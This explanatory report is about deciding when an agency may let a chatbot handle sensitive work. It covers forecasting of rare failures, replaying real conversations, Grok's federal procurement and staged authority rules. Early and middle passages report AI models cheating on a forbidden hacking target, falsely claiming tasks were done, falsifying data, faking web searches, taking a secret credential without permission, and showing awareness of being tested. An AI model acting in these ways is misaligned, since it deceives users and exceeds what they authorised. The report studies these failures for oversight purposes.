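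Even a model that isn't scheming may cheat on hard tasks after behaving well on easy ones. OpenAI gave models some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and placed a forbidden but easier target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time at maximum effort, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-5.6 Sol would have had much less to gain from cheating on problems it could solve honestly, so its record on easy problems might have looked clean.

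The best reply is that most failures so far have been ordinary and have left traces. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the most common failures were simple forms of deception, such as a model claiming to have finished a task it hadn't done. Waymo's cars had entered work zones many times before the ban. If the agency's chatbot gets deadlines wrong in routine conversations, it will probably get them wrong in sensitive ones too, and reviewers can find and count the routine errors now.

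This reply is convincing for the kinds of failure it describes, which are the ones the agency is most likely to face. But it relies on failures that somebody found, and a model that hid its misconduct well would not appear in that evidence. OpenAI expects the potential for harmful scheming to grow as models take on tasks with more serious consequences. The routine record should therefore raise the agency's confidence that the chatbot is careful much more than its confidence that the chatbot isn't concealing anything.

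A model's behaviour can improve when the stakes are higher. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. At the original rate there would have been about 34 cases, so the difference isn't due to chance. The model might take more care when harm is likely, or the explanation might have made the task easier to recognise as a test.

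### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A developer can estimate the chance of some rare failures before they occur. One safe answer to a dangerous request doesn't show whether the model would answer safely every time or only 999 times in 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each request's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows a particular bad behaviour. They calculate p from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many answers.

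A few requests usually carry much of the risk, and a busier service will receive more extreme ones. To predict how extreme, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a service with n requests, about one request should fall in the top 1/n. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving gives the approximate score of the riskiest request, which can then be turned back into a probability:

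Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a, and p = e^(−e^(−Q(n)))

Suppose the fitted line puts the riskiest request at 1 in 10,000 for a set of 100 requests, and at 1 in 1,000 for a set of 1,000. Then a is about −8.0 and b about −22.4, and the forecast continues like this:

| Number of requests | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

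A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly see no bad answers. But 100,000 requests would probably include one that produces a bad answer about once in every 50 tries.

The risk can also be high without any especially dangerous request. The chance of at least one bad answer, when each request gets one answer, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 requests that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, this comes to 63%.

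Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how likely the most effective request among 10,000 to 90,000 would be to elicit the instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some forecasts must have been very far off.

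The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. It did better when models answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under thousands of different system prompts. Its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 0.05, but this rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the model prefer the bad option. A model may also act differently with real tools than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

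An error by a factor of 50 would be serious for the agency, since an apparent risk of 1 in 100,000 could really be 1 in 2,000. If the provider doesn't return token probabilities, the measurements also require many sampled answers per request. With only 100 samples, a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer would almost always produce no bad answers.

More importantly, Jones and colleagues assume that test requests come from the same mix as real ones and that attackers don't adapt. The method could help the agency judge what might happen if its volume of routine enquiries grew a hundredfold. It wouldn't help with the move to sensitive work unless the agency first collected realistic sensitive requests.

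### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, all at OpenAI, forecast a new model's behaviour by letting it answer old conversations. They call this deployment simulation, and it works as follows:

1. They choose user messages at random from recent real conversations, keep everything up to each message, and delete what followed.
2. The candidate model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
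4. AI graders with fixed instructions count each known kind, which gives a forecast of how common it will be.
5. After release, the same graders examine the new model's real conversations, so that OpenAI can compare the forecast with what happened.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attachments, so the forecasts may not apply to an agency that uses a model in one of those ways.

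Williams and colleagues' replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases where a behaviour's frequency changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen for their difficulty, was right in 7. The rates forecast from the replays were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the data from real use. The replays beat an assumption of no change on only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and their average score was no better. They did better on the 11 behaviours that really changed, beating that assumption on 8 of them. An operator would thus gain little from a replay when an update changes almost nothing, but can't know beforehand which updates those are.

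The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An audit of replays would still have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

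Replays are also much harder to recognise as tests than conventional tests are. When the researchers asked a model to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of the replays as evaluations, about the same as the 5.4% of real conversations it mislabelled. For every conventional test, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as evaluations.

Organisations without access to a provider's logs can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues' forecasts from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. The agency's own saved conversations would suit its purposes better, if its privacy rules allow it to reuse them.

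### Replaying agents' work

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and services that have since changed. An unreleased model working on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second model to imitate the tools' responses, with help from a copy of the original files and records of earlier tool calls. In a trial with about 120,000 coding sessions, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without this help and 49.5% of the time with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

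Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with that model and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, defined as actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference far too large to be chance. In one flagged task, GPT-6 Astra had to find out why users were getting duplicate notifications. Without asking, it took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read messages.

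None of the flagged actions appeared to be part of a broader harmful plan. Less serious flags also fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, which supports the view that minor failures are evidence about major ones. The link isn't reliable for every behaviour, because GPT-6 Astra searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, also showed evaluation awareness in its reasoning more often, in 9.6% of replays compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original sessions, which came from several models, was 0.76%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so openly expressed awareness doesn't explain its better result. But if awareness keeps rising in newer models, replays will lose some of their advantage over conventional tests.

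Tests before release can stop a model from reaching users. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI withheld the model in September because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. The company attributed the decision to internal testing, but Rai doesn't mention whether that testing included replays.

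Replays have the same gaps as the conversations they start from. If the agency replayed its 120,000 conversations through a new snapshot, it would learn how that snapshot handles routine enquiries. Only about 2,400 of those conversations resemble sensitive work, and none of them includes a request to stop a payment.

Replaying old conversations can also miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations where trouble is likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sample. They acknowledge that this may still miss failures caused by a new ability if the old conversations gave the model too few chances to use it.

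## How organisations decide to admit a chatbot to sensitive work

The agency's replays and forecasts cover little beyond the routine enquiries they start from, so its managers will have incomplete evidence when they decide whether to use the chatbot for sensitive work. The US government faced a similar decision about Grok, the xAI chatbot whose posts caused public scandals in 2025. Parts of the government disagreed, and one reached opposite conclusions about the same model within months.

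### Grok in the US government

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys technology for other federal agencies. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said in FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* that it approves "model families" when they pass its sets of evaluations. A planned deal with xAI had reportedly fallen through after Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. In late August, according to Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*, a senior GSA official emailed staff that Grok had to return to the purchasing list "ASAP per the WH" (White House).

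GSA's safety team then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 and tried to reproduce the July failures. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* reports that GSA decided agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. In September, GSA (2025) offered it for 42 cents per agency and argued that wide access to advanced AI would make government more efficient.

A GSA report later concluded that Grok 4 was not safe or well aligned enough for general use across the federal government. The News International's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff* cites the Wall Street Journal for this finding and for a warning that biased data could easily corrupt the model. The Insider, also citing the Journal, reports that the head of GSA took these concerns to the White House around the turn of the year and that GSA suspended its own staff's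 use of Grok for several months.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. "Usable within guidelines" could be a lower standard than "fit for general federal use", and the model or the tests may have changed between the two findings. Outsiders can't tell because the public sees neither the government versions of these models nor their test results, as Lawfare points out.

Dnes.bg's *Grok на Мъск ще бъде използван от Пентагона въпреки опасенията за безопасността* reports that the White House chief of staff was satisfied by the explanation that the government's Grok is separate from the public one. The government's version may well have different instructions and filters, so the public version's posts on X are weak evidence of how it will behave. Good behaviour by the public version would be equally weak evidence, so the government's version needs a record of its own.

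In a classified review, the National Security Agency (NSA) had earlier found security problems in Grok that other models didn't have, according to the Journal's account, which Senator Warren (2026) quotes in a letter to the defence secretary. The review dates from November 2024, eight months before xAI released Grok 4, so it didn't cover that model, but its findings are a reason to test it.

In February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to let xAI's model into classified systems, where Claude had been the only one available, according to *Pentagon, Musk's xAI reach agreement to use Grok in classified systems* (News, 2026). xAI had accepted the Pentagon's condition that the model be available for "all lawful use". Anthropic had refused because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies,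 including xAI's owner, SpaceX, according to *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the main reasons in September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying it was a mistake to rely on one model when the leading model changes every month. He also said military users found Grok "way faster" than the alternatives. These are good reasons to have several suppliers, but they don't show how often Grok fails.

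Warren asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation process. In August, when Grok joined the Pentagon's general AI platform, the department announced that it had cleared the chatbot for Impact Level 5. Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that these levels concern whether a hosting environment can safely store and process sensitive data. The clearance therefore doesn't show whether Grok went through that process, and a chatbot that keeps files secure could still summarise them wrongly.

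The strongest public claim about Grok's performance in sensitive use comes from a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports that a targeting system helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and that Stanley credited Grok with greatly increased efficiency. These claims describe speed and give no error rate. Stanley was arguing against a lawsuit that threatened xAI's data centre. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing doesn't describe Grok making battlefield decisions by itself.

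Civilian agencies were more reluctant. Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) found that only three of more than 400 federal AI uses with a named vendor involved Grok or xAI, while 234 involved OpenAI's technology. A source told Reuters that xAI had lost a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs because the chatbot didn't meet the department's requirements.

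Neither side, in its published reasons, cites how much Claude had been used without a major incident. The Pentagon removed Claude over contract terms, although it had been in use on the classified networks the longest. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in September, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, and a month later GSA widened its own agreement with the company.

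### What the rules require

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency has to test the system under realistic conditions and assess its likely impact before using it. Once the system is in use, the agency has to monitor its performance, train the staff who oversee it and give people a way to appeal. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it unless a senior official grants a waiver.

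GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* shows how one agency applies this. A member of the safety team becomes the steward of each proposed use and must summarise it for the rest of the team in their own words. This is a sensible check, because the steward needs to be able to explain what the chatbot will do in order to judge what might go wrong. Under federal guidance, agencies should also reassess a system that presents a serious risk instead of relying on an earlier approval, according to another Lawfare article. An essay from the Yale Journal on Regulation goes further and argues that Grok's failures disqualify it under the administration's own standards.

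In health care, a chatbot that diagnoses illness or recommends treatment may count as a medical device. If it does, its maker generally needs the FDA's authorisation before selling it. Afterwards, the maker must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, normally within 30 days. It must also report any malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. A hospital chatbot that only books appointments would usually fall outside these rules.

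Banks' approach to checking models is based on guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. The agencies asked banks to have each model validated by people independent of its developers, to compare its predictions with what happened, and to review it at least once a year. They wrote the guidance for models that produce numbers, such as credit scores. It is harder to apply to a chatbot because there may be no single right answer to compare its output with.

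None of these three sets of requirements appears to include a minimum period of incident-free use. Under all three, an organisation must test and monitor, but mostly decides for itself how much is enough.

### Twin-engine aircraft on long routes

Aviation ties permission to measured reliability. US rules long kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, in case an engine failed. Under a scheme known as ETOPS, for extended operations, the Federal Aviation Administration began to allow 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988.

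The permitted distance depends on how often engines of that type shut down in flight on that type of aircraft across the worldwide fleet. The target is one shutdown per 20,000 engine-hours for 120-minute routes, one per 50,000 for 180-minute routes and one per 100,000 for longer routes. A manufacturer that relies on service experience normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours. At one shutdown per 50,000 hours, that would include about five shutdowns, so the FAA can measure the rate instead of inferring it from a clean record. The agency considering the chatbot would need 500,000 conversations to expect five major incidents at its limit of one per 100,000.

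An aircraft can tolerate an engine shutdown because it has another engine. If two engines each meet the 180-minute target, the chance that one shuts down on a ten-hour flight is about 1 in 2,500. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. If the failures are independent, both happen on about one flight in 42 million. ETOPS rules help keep failures independent, for example by restricting work by the same mechanic on both engines during one maintenance visit.

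A second chatbot built on the same model is a poor substitute for a second engine, because a question that misleads one copy will often mislead the other. Chatbots also lack most of the conditions that make the engine figures trustworthy. Pilots notice and report a shutdown, whereas a claimant may never learn that an answer was wrong. The manufacturer can't quietly alter an engine in service, as a chatbot's supplier may be able to do with its model. Airlines worldwide pool flight hours from closely similar engines, but a chatbot's customers use different prompts and tools and rarely share their incident logs.

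A system can also qualify through analysis and testing, without long service. The FAA approved the Boeing 777 to fly routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport before it carried its first paying passengers in 1995, based on extensive design analysis and testing. This was possible because engineers understood how engines fail and could run them through thousands of simulated flights. Nobody has a comparably complete account of how a language model fails.

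### How review and reversal lower the requirement

The agency can, however, copy the principle that no single failure should be enough to cause a disaster. Abbas and colleagues recommend separating the drafting of text from the authority to act. In their example, an assistant may write the explanation for a refund but can't issue the refund without a separate check. They also set fixed limits on severe harms, which no cost saving can justify exceeding.

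Suppose that officials read every answer before it goes out and catch a share c of the dangerous ones. If the chatbot drafts dangerous answers at rate p, they reach claimants at rate p(1 − c), and officials catch them at rate pc. After n conversations without a catch, the rule of three limits pc to 3/n. To show that the rate reaching claimants is below a limit L, the agency therefore needs

n = 3(1 − c) / (cL)

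With the agency's limit of 1 in 100,000, and an assumed 5,000 sensitive conversations a month, this gives:

| Share of dangerous drafts caught | Conversations needed without a catch | Time at 5,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300,000 | 5 years |
| 80% | 75,000 | 15 months |
| 90% | 33,300 | 7 months |
| 99% | 3,000 | 3 weeks |

Officials who catch only half of the dangerous drafts halve the harm but also miss half of the evidence, so they save the agency no time compared with an unreviewed chatbot whose every incident comes to light. Good reviewers make a big difference, so the agency should measure what share of dangerous drafts its officials catch before relying on that figure. If they catch 29 out of 29 dangerous drafts planted as a test, the agency can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of similar ones. It should keep planting drafts for as long as the review continues,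 because people who read thousands of good answers tend to stop looking for bad ones.

Reversible actions help in a similar way. The agency classes a loss as moderate, not as a major incident, if it makes the loss good within 14 days. If the agency restores nine in ten wrongly stopped payments within that time, the chatbot can wrongly stop one payment in 10,000 conversations and the service will still meet the limit. The agency can test this by making 29 deliberate errors on dummy accounts and checking that staff correct all of them in time.

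Appeals correct only errors that someone notices. A claimant who believes a wrong answer has no reason to appeal, and an appeal can't undo an overdose. The agency also can't work out the combined protection of two safeguards by simply multiplying their effects, because a summary that misleads the first official may also mislead the one who hears the appeal.

### A staged rule for the agency

The following rule widens the chatbot's authority in five stages. Its thresholds are illustrative, based on 5,000 sensitive conversations a month and the agency's existing definition of a major incident. A "dangerous" answer is one that could cause harm at level 3 or 4.

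| Stage | Exposure target | Permitted harm | What counts as an incident | Restart rule | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed snapshot | None | None | A change that the provider can't explain | Any new snapshot begins here | The provider offers no dated snapshot |
| 2. Entry tests | 3,000 fresh sensitive requests, including attacks | None, since no claimant sees the answers | A dangerous answer | Repeat after any change to weights, prompt, filters or tools | The first dangerous answer |
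| 3. Supervised use | 34,000 conversations, with officials reading every answer | An average of about 0.2 major incidents | A dangerous draft, or a major incident | New weights return the chatbot to stage 1, and other changes to stage 2 | A second dangerous draft, or any major incident |
| 4. Limited use | 15,000 conversations on reversible tasks, at most 2,500 a month | An average of 0.15 major incidents | A major incident | As in stage 3 | The first major incident |
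| 5. Wider use | No end point, with a review every six months | An average of 0.6 major incidents a year | A major incident | As in stage 3 | A second major incident within 12 months, or any at level 4 |

At the first stage, the agency should also check that its contract allows the work. OpenAI's contracts with the Defense Department exclude "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A similar clause might cover a decision to stop someone's benefits. The snapshot also has to remain available long enough, because stages 3 and 4 together take about 13 months, much longer than gemini-3.7-flash lasted.

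Passing the entry tests shows only that dangerous answers are rarer than about 1 in 1,000 on requests like those in the test. The agency's limit is a hundred times lower, but this result is enough to begin supervised use, because that stage stops when officials catch a second dangerous draft, which keeps harm low. If they catch 90% of dangerous drafts, about 0.2 on average will get past them before the second catch, however often the chatbot produces them. The first catch raises the exposure target to about 53,000 conversations. Reading 5,000 answers a month at three minutes each takes 250 hours, roughly the work of two full-time staff.

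After a clean supervised stage, the agency can estimate that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 drafts are dangerous. That rate is low enough to allow limited use without prior review, provided staff reverse at least nine in ten errors in time. This conclusion depends on the catch rate, the clean record and the reversal rate. Each is estimated with 95% confidence, so the agency can claim only about 85% confidence in all three together. It could raise that figure with more planted drafts and a longer supervised stage.

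The 15,000 conversations during limited use are meant to show whether appeals and corrections work with real claimants, while the volume is low enough for staff to investigate every mistake. They add little statistical evidence about major incidents.

A single incident doesn't end wider use, because a chatbot exactly at the limit would have a 45% chance of at least one incident in a year, but only a 12% chance of two or more. After either kind of stop, the chatbot goes back to supervised use once the agency has found the cause, or to the beginning if the repair requires a new model.

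Even in the last stage, officials keep every decision that the agency can't reverse. Handing those decisions to the chatbot would require 300,000 clean conversations, which would take five years at this volume, and the snapshot is unlikely to last that long. The agency could collect some of this evidence faster by having the chatbot draft answers to cases that officials have already closed.

### The cost of waiting

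Caution also harms people if the chatbot would do better than the people now doing the work. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, says in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* that rapid advances in technology can make lengthy trials moot. By the time an agency has spent 13 months admitting one model, a better one may already be on sale.

Suppose that the agency's officials, working without the chatbot, cause a major incident in one of every 20,000 sensitive cases. Over five years and 300,000 cases, they would cause about 15 major incidents, while a chatbot exactly at the agency's limit would cause about three. If the chatbot is that good, waiting five years for proof would expose claimants to about 12 more major incidents than admitting it now.

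But the agency doesn't know that the chatbot is that good. After the entry tests, its rate of dangerous answers could still be close to 1 in 1,000. If each one caused a major incident, an unsupervised chatbot would do as much damage in three months as the officials do in five years. The objection therefore strongly supports starting supervised use early, but gives little reason to skip supervision.

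Comparing the chatbot with officials can also loosen or tighten the target. If the agency only requires the new service to be no worse than the old one, the limit becomes 1 in 20,000. An unreviewed chatbot would then need 60,000 clean conversations instead of 300,000. Assuming officials catch 90% of dangerous drafts, the supervised stage would shrink from seven months to about six weeks. But if officials made a major error only once in a million cases, a chatbot at the agency's present limit would make them ten times as often.

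To use this argument, the agency has to assess its officials by the same definition of harm as the chatbot, and look just as hard for their mistakes. It should also count the harm caused by delay. A claimant who falls into debt while waiting two months for a decision has suffered serious harm on the agency's own scale, even if the decision is correct.

Major incidents are too rare to compare, but the agency could compare rates of smaller errors. It could randomly assign cases either to officials working alone or to officials who receive the chatbot's drafts. Reviewers would then judge the decisions without knowing which group they came from. If 5% of decisions contain an error under the old process and 3% under the new one, about 1,500 cases in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because this tests the whole process, it would include any errors that occur because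 officials think less carefully when they are given a draft.

A chatbot with the same error rate as officials may still do more harm, because it can repeat one mistake with every claimant in the same circumstances, while officials make different mistakes from one another. A wrong rule about part-time carers, for instance, could affect hundreds of them before anyone wins an appeal. The agency might therefore reasonably demand a lower error rate from the chatbot, or cap the number of similar cases it can decide before an official checks a sample.
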